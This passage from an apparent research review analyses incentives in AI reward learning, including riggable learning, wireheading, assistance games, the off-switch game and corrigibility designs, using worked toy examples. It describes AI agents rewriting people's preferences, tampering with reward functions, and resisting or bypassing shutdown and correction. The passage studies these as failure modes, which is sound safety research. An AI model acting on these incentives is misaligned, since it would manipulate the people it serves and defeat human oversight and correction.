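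### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) formally defines learning that an agent can and can't steer. In the paper, a reward function scores a complete history of actions and observations. A learning process ρ is a rule that gives the probability P(*R* | *h*, ρ) of each reward function *R* after each complete history *h*. An environment μ determines how likely each observation is after each action. The agent's prior ξ assigns a probability to each environment, and its policy π determines how it acts.

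Let e_ρ(*h*) = Σ_R P(*R* | *h*, ρ) × *R*. This is the average of the reward functions, weighted by what the agent believes at the end of history *h*. The process is unriggable if, from every partial history *h_m*, the sum

Σ_h P(*h* | *h_m*, π, ξ) × e_ρ(*h*)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is riggable. Roughly, an unriggable process satisfies conservation of expected ethics.

The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η, linking reward functions to environments, such that

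P(*R* | *h*, ρ) = Σ_μ P(*R* | η, μ) × P(μ | *h*, ξ)

for every reward function and every complete history. In an uninfluenceable process, the environment determines which reward function is right, and the agent's history is only evidence about which environment it is in. An environment specifies how people would respond to actions the agent never takes, so it resembles the richer kind of "world" that the commenter on *Cake, or death!* had in mind.

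The paper's running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts whatever that parent says. Becoming a banker is easier and scores 10 under the banker reward function, while becoming a doctor scores only 1 under the doctor function.

| What the child believes about the parents | The learning process is |
|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | uninfluenceable |
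| Each is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | riggable |

If the parents' answers are independent, the child expects an even mixture of the two reward functions whichever parent it asks, so it can't rig the result. But consider the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". Asking the mother makes the banker function certain, and asking the father makes the doctor function certain. η would have to assign both functions, each with certainty, to the same environment, which is impossible, so the process is influenceable.

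The child's updating rule is the same in every row, and only its beliefs about its parents differ. A designer therefore can't tell whether a rule is riggable without knowing what the agent will believe about the people it learns from. An agent that knows a button will make people give the convenient answer, and whose rule accepts that answer, is in the same position as a child who knows the mother will say "banker".

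An AI can rig its learning process without a magic button. *Rigging is a form of wireheading* describes a bot that earns reward for admitting users to the secret parts of a forum if they know the password. The process is unriggable while the bot can only ask users for the password. If it can send any message, it can tell every user the password and then let them all in. The post defines rigging by whether the agent's actions causally affect what it is supposed to be learning about.

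The delivery robot in *This should cause CIRL to have motivated and manipulative learning* has the same motive as the order-taking drone. Reaching the workplace uses more energy, so it will force the customer to say "home" if it can. (CIRL is a model in which an AI assists a person whose preferences it has to infer.)

Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Not every unriggable process is uninfluenceable, as the example of the child with independent parents shows, but they do prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, some uninfluenceable process over a large enough set of environments has the same expected reward function after every history, so the same policies are best for both.

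The theorem doesn't make unriggable agents any safer, because the matching process may assign strange goals. For the child with independent parents, the paper gives a matching process that assigns 1.5 times the banker function minus 0.5 times the doctor function to the environment where both parents say "banker", and an even mixture of the two functions where the parents disagree. The child still asks whichever parent is more convenient. The theorem shows only that some set of goals would make this behaviour count as discovering a fact.

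### Choosing the worse option for every goal

Unriggable processes do guarantee that the best policy never "sacrifices reward with certainty", meaning it never chooses a course when another is sure to score higher on every reward function the agent might learn. Riggable processes lack this guarantee. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother lowers the score by 1 point under either reward function.

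| | Score under the banker function | Score under the doctor function |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father scores 1 point more than asking the mother under either function. But the child will adopt the banker function if it asks the mother and the doctor function if it asks the father. It therefore expects 9 points from asking the mother and 1 from asking the father, so it asks the mother. It would do so as long as the penalty for asking her was below 9 points.

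A further theorem shows that a process is riggable if and only if its reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy sacrifices reward with certainty. Relabelling replaces each reward function with another while preserving mixtures, so a half-and-half mixture of two functions becomes a half-and-half mixture of their replacements. A riggable process may therefore cause no trouble with its present goals but still lead to dominated choices if a designer gives it different goals without changing its structure.

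The child's reward functions and updating rule combine into one fixed function, which scores "ask the mother, hear banker" at 9 and "ask the father, hear doctor" at 1. The child maximises that function perfectly. In *Value learners & wireheading*, Steiner likewise says of Dewey's formalism that a utility function that changes with the interaction history is just another utility function of that history. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the combined function alone isn't enough to tell whether the learning process is riggable. A tester who wants to know why an agent would press the button has to examine its learning rule as well as its overall score.

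The paper also reports simulations of the parents example on a grid of 12 squares. Entering the money square scores 10 under the banker function, entering the stethoscope square scores 1 under the doctor function, and each turn subtracts 0.1. The father is one square from the start and the mother is two. The standard agent keeps an even mixture of the two functions if it asks neither parent. The researchers compared it with an agent whose goal is whatever the mother would say, whether or not it asks her, and scored both by her answer.

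| What the agents believe | What the standard agent does | Score it expects | Score by the mother's answer | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Answers are independent | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
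| Parents agree, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother is sure to say "banker", the standard agent still goes to ask her, even though it already knows the answer, because its rule responds only to answers it has received. When both parents are sure to say "doctor", it avoids them, just as the cake-or-death agent avoided hearing "cake". The simulations are small enough to check by hand. They show that Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, can find these policies, but not how often a larger system would.

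### A button that rewrites people at random

A button that always produces the answer "death" violates conservation of expected ethics if the agent's rule accepts the answer. A button that tosses a coin doesn't. Armstrong (2016), in *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough*, imagines an AI that learns from human answers and builds a robot to rewire humans at random to answer one way or the other. Another robot works out how humans are going to answer and rewires them to answer the opposite way. Both respect the condition, and he calls neither ideal. (A comment under the post adds that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same condition under the name "Weak Desire Reflection".)

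The gain from pressing the random button is easiest to calculate when cakes and deaths are equally easy to produce. Suppose the agent can make three cakes or three deaths, gives each utility function a probability of 0.5, and has nobody honest to ask. Either choice has an expected utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If the button makes people say "cake" or "death" at random, with equal probability, and the agent's learning rule accepts their answer, the agent will make three of whatever they say and score 3.

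Willingness to pay = 3 − 1.5 = 1.5

The agent has no preference between the answers, and pressing the button doesn't change the expected probability of either. It gains because it becomes certain which goal to pursue. While it is unsure between the two goals, anything it does earns half the full score, but after the coin toss it can earn the full score. Measured by what people would have said if left alone, it makes the right thing half the time and averages 1.5, which is no better than guessing.

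If the agent can get an honest answer without losing any utility, it expects 3 whether it presses the button or asks, so it is indifferent. If asking lowers its utility by 0.4 and pressing doesn't lower it at all, the agent presses the button.

The parents example supports this result, although it has no button. The mother can stand for a person left alone, and the father for the same person after the coin toss. The parents answer independently, and each is equally likely to give either answer, so the process is unriggable but influenceable. In the simulation, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected a score of 5.2 but got 2.45 when judged by the mother's answer.

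The robot that reverses people's answers resembles a chess example in the same paper. A coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and the agent earns 1 point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The process is unriggable, because each reward function has a probability of one half either way. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the agent will still choose the reversal, since losing on purpose is much easier than winning. If it would win half its games and can lose at will, the reversal raises its average score from half a point to 1 point per game.

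Armstrong's stronger condition rules out both robots if its facts include what people would have said without interference. Suppose they would have said "cake". The agent gives cake a probability of 1 after an honest question, 0.5 on average after random rewiring, and 0 after a reversal. The stronger condition requires these three figures to be equal.

Requiring the process to be uninfluenceable doesn't always rule out the random button. Suppose the coin is the agent's only possible source of answers, and count its two results as two environments. A rule that assigns cake to one environment and death to the other matches the agent's updating exactly, because an agent that doesn't press stays evenly divided. The process is therefore uninfluenceable, although pressing is still worth 1.5. The 2020 paper doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from the definition. The goal must depend on a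 fact the agent can't change, but that fact needn't have anything to do with what people want. In a follow-up post, *Learning desiderata*, Armstrong treats unbiased learning and safe learning as separate aims.

A designer could avoid this case by specifying that only the answers of unaltered people count, but the agent would then need a definition of an unaltered person. Armstrong and colleagues note a similar difficulty in their example, where someone has to define "asking" and "parent". They also warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Designers who want an unriggable process therefore have to make many decisions before they switch the system on, when they know least about what they will need to correct.

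## Agents whose target does not move when people are rewritten

Armstrong's conditions restrict how an agent's view of its goals may change as it learns. A designer can also try to remove the motive for pressing the button by giving the agent a target that the button doesn't change. An observation-utility agent judges every future with the utility function it has now, whatever rewritten people would later tell it. In an assistance game, the AI serves preferences that nothing it does can change. Both designs pass the simplest form of the test, but whether they pass in general depends on how the designer describes what people want and on how the button rewrites them.

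### Scoring plans with today's function

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the observation-utility agent with the example of a reward button. Programmers press the button whenever AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, does something they like. AIXI would get more reward by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want. The programmers could instead build the button into the agent as a sealed box that issues rewards and punishes attempts to modify the box. An agent that understands the box will still try to take control of it, because its goal is still a high output from the box.

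An observation-utility agent avoids this problem by feeding the predicted outcome of each plan into the box as it is today, rather than predicting the score the box will give after the plan is carried out. It then picks the plan with the highest score. The current box therefore scores any plan to tamper with it. Demski and Garrabrant credit this kind of agent to Dewey. They find it striking that a reinforcement learner works against one safeguard after another, while an observation-utility agent doesn't have the problem at all.

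Everitt and colleagues call the same principle current-reward-function optimisation, and say that Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, in 2007, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. Let Θ_t be the reward function in force at time *t*, and S_t the state of the world at that time. A standard agent choosing an action at time *k* maximises the expected value of

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_t)

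over the later time steps, and a current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

Σ_t R(S_t; Θ_k)

The two sums differ only in the subscript on Θ. An agent can raise the first by changing Θ_t, but it can't raise the second this way because Θ_k was already in place when it acted.

Hibbard finds the same pattern in his own motives. Becoming addicted to methamphetamine would stop him from valuing his health or his relations with his wife. By his current values, addiction is a bad outcome, even if his later self would be content with it.

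Steiner's flagger becomes an observation-utility agent if it scores all later decisions with the network it has today. That network gives −1 for flagging a 4, no matter how many people would approve after a button press, so pressing the button no longer produces the 200-point gain it did for the original planner.

### A reason to block corrections

The later network still matters to the flagger, because it will make the later decisions. Suppose 1,000 images remain, and honest teaching would reverse the flagger's decisions on 100 of them. Today's network counts all 100 reversals as mistakes. Suppose also that a flagger whose network approves everything decides at random and gets half the images right.

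| What people's later verdicts do | Score by today's network | Willingness to pay for the change from honest verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the flagger honestly | 900 − 100 = 800 | – |
| Approve everything | 500 − 500 = 0 | −800 |
| Agree with today's network | 1,000 | +200 |

The flagger would give up as much as 800 points to stop someone from making people easy to please. It would also give up as much as 200 to make people share its current opinions, because they would then stop correcting it. It therefore passes the test with Steiner's kind of button but fails when the button makes its teachers agree with it.

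Everitt and colleagues work through a similar case in a small grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also change the rewards directly by stepping on certain tiles. An optimal standard agent uses the tiles to make both rocks and diamonds rewarding, then collects both. An optimal current-reward-function agent leaves the tiles alone, but if it foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop gathering rocks, it also avoids the user and goes on gathering them.

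An agent of this kind can accept the correction if it ignores how a changed reward function would affect its later actions. It plans as if it will keep using its current function, so it has no incentive to seek or avoid the user, and it ends up gathering diamonds. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two versions depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. These are deductions about optimal agents, so they show which behaviour each design rewards, but a trained system might not behave that way.

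The deductions also assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If people can inspect the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. They also assume that the function scores the state of the world without referring to its own later contents. A flagger that scored "decisions my later network will approve" would violate this assumption and would again gain from easy approval.

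### The easy problem and the hard problem

Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* calls a reinforcement learner's incentive to hack whatever supplies its reward the "easy problem of wireheading". Observation-utility agents solve it. The "hard problem" arises when the utility function has to include something like how much a person likes the plan, which Demski says is usually open to manipulation. Everitt matches the easy problem with reward function tampering and the hard problem with feedback tampering. However, the 2021 version of Everitt and colleagues' paper counts feedback tampering as a form of reward function tampering.

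An example in *Embedded Agency* shows why judging by today's function doesn't solve the hard problem. Suppose a drug makes people care only about taking it. An observation-utility agent whose function is to satisfy human preferences could have a motive to give people the drug, because their preferences would then be easier to satisfy. If, to invent a figure, the agent can satisfy 70 per cent of what people want now and can supply as much of the drug as anyone likes, giving it to everyone would raise that figure to 100 per cent.

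Willingness to pay = 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.3

The agent evaluates the drugged world with today's function, which is to satisfy people's preferences, and that world gets the maximum score. The agent hasn't changed its function or predicted that a later one will be more generous. The protection that worked for the flagger fails here because the function refers to people's preferences, which the drug can change.

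A designer can avoid some versions of the problem by making the utility function refer to the world rather than to reports about it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines utility on a model of the environment that the agent learns from its observations and actions. If the agent put a false picture in front of its own camera, its model would still contain the real scene behind the picture, and the utility function would score that scene. This approach requires an accurate model, but Hibbard argues that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious failures than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself.

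This approach suits the flagger but doesn't help with the drug, because an agent with a perfect model of the world would correctly predict that drugged people want only the drug, and that they get it.

The function can also come to depend on people without the designer noticing. *Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a system that learns what counts as building a bridge from labelled examples. The system may conclude that the phrase means "whatever people labelled as building a bridge", which fits the examples at least as well as the intended meaning. More examples don't help, because every example people label supports both readings. The same thing could happen to the flagger. If its network has learned to recognise "an image that people call a 9", rewriting people may turn every scribble into a 9 by the flagger's current standard.

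### Serving a preference the AI cannot see

Assistance games try to let the AI care about what a person wants without letting it choose what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define a game with two players, a human and a robot. Before play starts, chance selects the initial state of the world and a reward parameter θ, which describes the human's preferences. The human sees θ and the robot does not, although it knows how likely each value is. At each step both players observe the state and act, and both receive the same reward,

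R(*s*, *a*_H, *a*_R; θ)

where *s* is the state and *a*_H and *a*_R are the two players' actions. Actions change *s*, but θ is static. The robot can learn about θ only from what the human does.

The robot doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own. If a person wants coffee in the morning, the robot should want the person to have coffee, without wanting any itself. Its objective stays the same throughout the game, and learning only improves its estimate of how to achieve that objective. This makes it a special kind of observation-utility agent, which is how *Stable Pointers to Value II* classifies it. The learning is also uninfluenceable in Armstrong's sense, because θ is static.

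Steiner's first drone expects 0.9 if it asks for the address and 0.5 if it guesses. Let θ be where the customer wants the sandwich, and suppose the button makes every customer say "work". After a press, the drone learns nothing by asking, so it guesses.

Willingness to pay = 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4

Like the customer-finding drone, it would pay to prevent the press, in this case as much as 0.4.

An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives the same result with larger numbers. A person makes office supplies, and their preference for paperclips over staples is a number θ between 0 and 1. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. This report adds the assumption that every value of θ is equally likely. The robot can get 50 without learning anything by making 50 of each. If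 the person makes two of whichever item they prefer, the robot can make 90 of the same item, which is worth 67.5 on average. Pressing a button that made the person choose at random would therefore lose the robot 17.5 on average, not counting the two items the person makes.

Everitt and colleagues generalise the point. Under assumptions like those for current-reward-function agents, such a robot can gain only more information about θ by influencing people's answers. It therefore has no motive to corrupt the answers, but it still has a motive to extract them, and their example is an agent that forcefully interrogates the user. The drone, for instance, would gain 0.1 from a button that made customers announce their wishes unasked, because it would no longer have to ask. People might object to such a button, but the drone would count their objections only if θ includes them.

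### Letting a person hold the off switch

An AI that treats people as a source of information also has a reason to let them stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) consider a robot that doesn't know the value, U, of its proposed action to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce the action and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. They prove that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

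For example, suppose that U is either 10 or −10, and that the robot assigns 10 a probability of 60 per cent. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action if U is 10 and blocks it if U is −10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If pressing a button made the human approve everything, waiting would be worth only 2, so the robot would give up as much as 4 to prevent the button from being pressed.

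Real people make mistakes, and the robot's willingness to wait depends on how many. Suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever value U has. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10*e*, and it beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. More generally, a robot that is sure of its action with probability *p* (at least one half) waits only if

*e* < 1 − *p*

In other words, the robot defers as long as the human's chance of being wrong is lower than the chance it assigns to being wrong itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, but they also find that the robot defers only if its uncertainty outweighs the human's errors. They accept that an AI should sometimes refuse to defer, and give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't let an unaccompanied toddler switch it off.

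*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which the human sends the robot a signal about their preferences. A robot facing a fully rational human never disables its switch. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and uncertainty may not be enough.

### When the AI has nothing left to learn

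The drone has a reason to protect its customer only until the customer answers. Pressing the button later can't spoil an answer the drone already has, so the value it places on pressing rises from −0.4 to 0. For the robot with the off switch, this value can become positive. Suppose the robot is now 99 per cent sure that its action is good, the human errs 2 per cent of the time, and the robot cannot act without approval. Waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 9.7. If a button made the human approve everything, the expected value would be 9.8, so the robot would give up as much as 0.1 to press it.

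These calculations apply to the button an older objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, explains the objection and prints a short debate about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, a co-author of both papers on the games. In its main example, an AI meant to serve human preferences has ended up wanting to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. While it doesn't know the colour, it might let people switch it off, reasoning that whatever they did next would at least be in the right colour. But it would do better to resist, find out that the colour is red, and make red paperclips.

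Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this option in their conclusion. Their proof assumes that the human's decision about the switch is the only source of information about U. If there are other sources, they write, the robot may have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from one of them, and then decide. In the example with 60 per cent confidence and a human who errs one time in ten, waiting has an expected value of 5. Bypassing the human and learning U by other means would have an expected value of 6, minus any utility lost in learning, so a robot that could do this would do it whenever that loss was below 1.

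Russell's main reply is that the paperclip example assumes the failure it is meant to demonstrate. An assistance-game AI starts with a broad range of hypotheses about what people want and narrows them gradually. It could become certain of something as wrong as coloured paperclips only if its designers had given every better hypothesis a probability of zero. While it remains uncertain, it has reason to act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He adds that a small error need not be a disaster. If the AI ends up with a function that secures people 99.9 per cent of the achievable value, they will probably still do far better than without its help.

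Yudkowsky answers that the AI stops deferring once further evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen before it is certain. It can also foresee that moment and start protecting itself earlier. He expects any learning rule that people know how to write today to settle on something far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that people never needed to stop, but he says even this AI wouldn't let them edit the rule.

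According to the post, the outcome of the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that can't be corrected. What the AI does with the button depends on the same question. Most people presumably have a strong preference against having their brains rewritten. If rewriting someone would lower the reward by 5 for that reason, an AI that has learned this would lose 5 by pressing, far more than the 0.1 it would gain from guaranteed approval. This holds even if people can teach it nothing more. An AI that has failed to learn this preference would count only the 0.1 gain.

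A designer might try to preserve deference by keeping the AI permanently uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that were more uncertain than the evidence justified. Past a certain point, the extra uncertainty strengthened the incentive to wait but made the robots less useful, and the loss was greater when they had more actions available. The researchers conclude that designers should represent the uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct.

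### A wrong model of the person

To learn θ from what people do, the AI needs a rule for how likely people are to give each answer under each value of θ. Everitt and colleagues point out that it can't learn this rule from experience, because it never observes θ. The designer has to supply it. Designers often assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones, but people whose brains the AI has rewritten need not behave like that.

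Suppose the drone's designer forgets the button and writes a rule that treats every answer as honest. If the drone believes that a press doesn't affect the customer's answers, it expects 0.9 either way and is indifferent to the button. It passes the test but has no reason to avoid pressing, and after a press it flies confidently to the workplace and is wrong half the time. If the drone has learned that rewritten customers always say "work", but its rule still treats the answer as proof of what they want, it becomes the order-taking drone, which gained 0.2 by pressing. An assistance game can therefore fail the test even though θ never moves, because the AI can still change its own estimate of θ.

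Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can remove the incentive to obey. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In one game out of ten, a sign error makes the AI calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The risky action then looks better than the safe one whatever θ is, so no advice about θ can change the AI's choice. In 5 per cent of games, the AI has the error and θ is 1, so the result is −50. These games contribute −2.5 to the average, and the others can add at most 1.9, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

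Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the AI treats the command as more evidence about θ. If the programmers force it to obey, a human with the right strategy can raise the average to 0.9. But when Carey gives the faulty AI a path on which it can't receive the command, it takes that path, because it expects people to sometimes order a shutdown by mistake. Carey doesn't discuss brain-rewriting, but a button that stopped people from giving the order would serve the AI just as well.

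The theorems about obedience don't cover this case, since they assume the AI draws the right conclusions about θ. Carey argues that a shutdown command is for emergencies in which other safeguards have failed, so it shouldn't depend on an error-free model of human preferences. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a disagreement over whether obedience that depends on what the AI has learned is "a feature" or "a bug".

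Hadfield-Menell, Russell and two colleagues proposed a check for bad models in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). As Carey describes it, the AI carries out people's suggestions for a fixed period and then tests whether its model would have predicted them. If it wouldn't, the AI defers to people from then on. Carey's counterexample is an AI that represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. It sees people choose this single action every time, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then always performs the bad version. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, together with an AI that has no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system is feasible within the assistance-game framework but doesn't build one.

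*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also separates obedience from the main calculation. It studies agents that maximise a single stream of reward in environments with an off switch and an action that permanently replaces the reward with a high constant. It proves that no single reward function makes these agents meet a standard set of five conditions for accepting correction in every such environment. The paper instead gives the agent several separate rewards in a strict order of priority, so the agent considers the task only after the safety rewards have ruled out forbidden actions.

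### Preferences at each moment

The drone's −0.4 also depends on θ staying the same when the button rewrites the customer. θ is fixed by definition in an assistance game, but a designer might reasonably want the AI to serve what people want at the time rather than what they wanted when the game began. The preference then becomes part of the state of the world, which the AI can change. Suppose the button makes customers actually want their sandwiches at work, as well as say they do.

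| What the drone tries to satisfy | EU(press) | EU(no press) | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer wanted before any press | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.4 |
| What the customer wants when the sandwich arrives | 1.0 | 0.9 | +0.1 |

In the second row, the drone no longer needs to ask what the customer wants, because it has decided that itself. The gain is small only because the penalty for asking is small and both flights are reliable. If one of the customer's possible wishes were very hard to satisfy, the drone would give up more to remove it. The same problem arises with the drug in *Embedded Agency*. Accurate beliefs about the customer don't prevent it, since the rewritten customer really wants what the drone delivers.

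Hadfield-Menell and colleagues exclude this case by making θ static, and later work has kept the assumption. *AssistanceZero* (2025) applies assistance games to an environment with about 10^400 possible values of θ, compared with around ten or fewer in some earlier studies, but it still selects θ once, at the start. A static θ protects the customer from the button, but it also means that the AI ignores every later change of mind, including those the customer reached without interference. A customer who freely decides at noon to eat at home would still get the sandwich at work, because that was the preference at the start of the game. To serve this customer well, the designer has to decide which changes in preference should move the target.

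## Designs that remove the AI's influence from its own calculation

A static target gives the AI no reason to rewrite people, but it also doesn't change when they honestly change their minds. A designer can instead let the target change and remove the AI's influence on it from the calculation the AI uses to choose actions. The AI still accepts updates, but it plans as though it couldn't influence them. Except for Steiner's, these designs deal with reward signals, shutdown orders and changes of goal. The calculations here extend them to the button.

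### A model that leaves the influence out

In *Value learners & wireheading*, Steiner proposes having the flagger predict its updates with a special model of future images, future decisions and the probability of each update given those. The model omits any way for the flagger's actions to influence the updates. Steiner adds that it "doesn't have to be right, it just has to exist".

Under this model, the flagger expects 800 points whether or not it presses the button, as it did when the tester cut the update channel. It would therefore give up no points to press the button.

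The flagger still gains from learning. Suppose it can use 50 of the images for unscored rounds in which people tell it the right answer, and this practice raises its accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent. It then expects 0.9 points on each of the remaining 950 images, or 855 in total, which is 55 more than it would expect without practice. Steiner notes that this incentive to learn is very narrow. If the training made better use of unlabelled images, the flagger would also have an incentive to learn about the world more broadly.

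To get both results, the designer has to make the flagger foresee that a practice round brings an answer, but not that it could change what the answer is. If the model gave the flagger's actions no effect on its updates, practice would be worthless, because the same updates would come without it. But getting an answer and influencing it can be hard to separate. The cake-or-death agent that chose between a hundred Harrys and one Gertrude decided what it would hear by deciding whom to ask.

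The special model also affects only the flagger's planning, so if a stranger presses the button, the network still trains on the rewritten verdicts and learns to approve everything.

### Doublethink

Steiner admits that it seems "a sort of weird doublethink" for an agent to judge actions by a world where they lack effects it could otherwise expect. He also thinks this somewhat resembles how people reason about moral information. For instance, a person who could talk themselves out of caring about a debt doesn't usually count the relief as a reason to do so.

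The doublethink can lower the flagger's score. After the button is pressed, its general knowledge of the world implies that people will approve everything, but its special model still predicts honest verdicts. It may then use 50 images for practice, hoping to gain 55 points, even though the rewritten people can teach it nothing.

Armstrong objects to a similar proposal, which would make an AI believe that nobody will ever press its off switch, because giving a false belief to a potentially superintelligent system would have unpredictable results. He prefers to change the AI's values. Suppose the switch sends a signal along a wire, where a random event very rarely blocks it. The designer gives each world where the signal gets through the score of the matching world where it is blocked. The AI then behaves as if the signal could never get through, even though it knows that the switch works.

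With the same change, the flagger would no longer need doublethink. It could correctly predict that rewritten people would approve everything and still score its decisions by the verdicts they would have given if left alone. Steiner's model is allowed to be wrong, but this approach would require the designer to define those verdicts.

### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Everitt and colleagues analyse these designs with causal influence diagrams. A square is the agent's decision, a diamond is its score, and a circle is anything else that matters. An arrow runs from each item to whatever it can directly affect.

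In a diagram of the original flagger, two paths lead from its action to its score. One runs through people's values, then their verdicts, then the flagger's later utility function. The other runs through the images it has flagged. The designer wants the flagger to raise its score only through the images.

An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from its action to its score, so removing any arrow on the path through people removes the incentive to influence them. The observation-utility agent has no arrow from its later utility function to its score. Steiner's remedy removes the arrow from the action to people's values in the model the flagger plans with, though the real button still works.

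A diagram also shows why the robot in an assistance game can gain only by making people's answers more informative. Every path from those answers to the robot's score passes through the robot's later actions.

Everitt and colleagues stress that a diagram can rule out an incentive but never prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* depend on another. If the flagger's network already gave every decision the maximum score, the path through people would be complete but the flagger would have nothing to gain. The arrows also don't show how large an effect is, so the tester still has to calculate the willingness to pay. An arrow may also be missing because the person who drew the diagram overlooked it. For example, they might overlook the paperclip maximiser's gain from people's cooperation, which affects its score without passing through any update.

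### What people would have said

The counterfactual design in that paper is the closest to Steiner's remedy. The agent acts in the real world but takes its utility function from an imagined world in which it followed a fixed, harmless policy. Its real actions have no causal effect on the imagined world, so the agent can't change the function.

Everitt and colleagues apply this to the grid world where a user corrects an agent that mistakenly values rocks. The harmless policy here is to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that the user would have told it to value diamonds under this policy. It therefore gathers diamonds and ignores the tiles that change its actual rewards.

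For the sandwich drone, the harmless policy could be to ask the customer and wait. Its target is then the customer's honest answer. Until it can predict that answer, it would give something up to prevent a button press, just as the customer-finding drone would.

This protection works only if the agent can predict well what people would have said, which requires their responses to work the same way in the real and imagined worlds. The agent may also ignore a real correction that people wouldn't have made under the harmless policy. If a drone flies dangerously and the customer tells it to slow down, the drone might ignore the order because the customer would never have given it to a drone that only waited. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore the effects of changes to the learning process, so that it wouldn't resist if people replaced a process that caused trouble.

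### Compensating the agent for a change of goal

Armstrong's indifferent agent keeps the path through people but cancels the gain. Suppose the agent maximises *u* until a signal tells it to maximise *v*. When the signal arrives, its utility becomes

*v* − E(*v* | *u* → *v*) + E(*u* | *u* → *u*) + a constant

Here *u* → *v* means the signal gets through, and *u* → *u* means it fails permanently, an outcome the designer makes extremely unlikely. The agent loses what it expects to score under the new goal and receives what it would have expected to score under the old one.

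Suppose an agent values cakes and can bake one. Pressing a button would make people tell it to value deaths instead, and it can cause three. If it judged by its later goal alone, it would gain 2 by pressing. With compensation, it expects 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, the same as if it hadn't pressed. An agent that starts out valuing deaths and faces a change to cakes expects 1 − 1 + 3 = 3, so it doesn't resist the change.

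Armstrong proves that the agent is indifferent between any two new goals, as long as the choice doesn't affect its score under the old one. The agent also gains nothing by making a new goal easier to satisfy. If rewriting people let it score 30 under the new goal, the designer's formula would subtract 30.

Less intuitively, the agent also plans as if its goal will never change, even when it knows that it will, because the compensation covers what it would have achieved with an unchanged goal. If it can gain 1 under its present goal by acting now or 2 by acting later, but its goal will have changed by then, it waits and gets neither.

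The designer has to specify which signal may change the agent's goal, and Armstrong wants the agent to resist changes made any other way. This is difficult when the signal comes from a person's brain, because a person the agent has rewritten can still send a valid signal. The agent's utilities also have to be bounded, or at least the agent must be unable to produce unlimited utility.

### Forbidding suspicious actions

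Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, restrict what the agent may do. Their agent uses rewards as evidence about which utility function is right. It also makes two predictions about the reward *r* in each state *s*. B(*r* | *s*) is the probability that it will observe that reward, allowing for any tampering. C(*r* | *s*) is the probability it would assign if only the right utility function determined the reward. The agent may take an action only if

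B(*r* | *s*) = C(*r* | *s*)

for every reward, in every state that the action might lead to.

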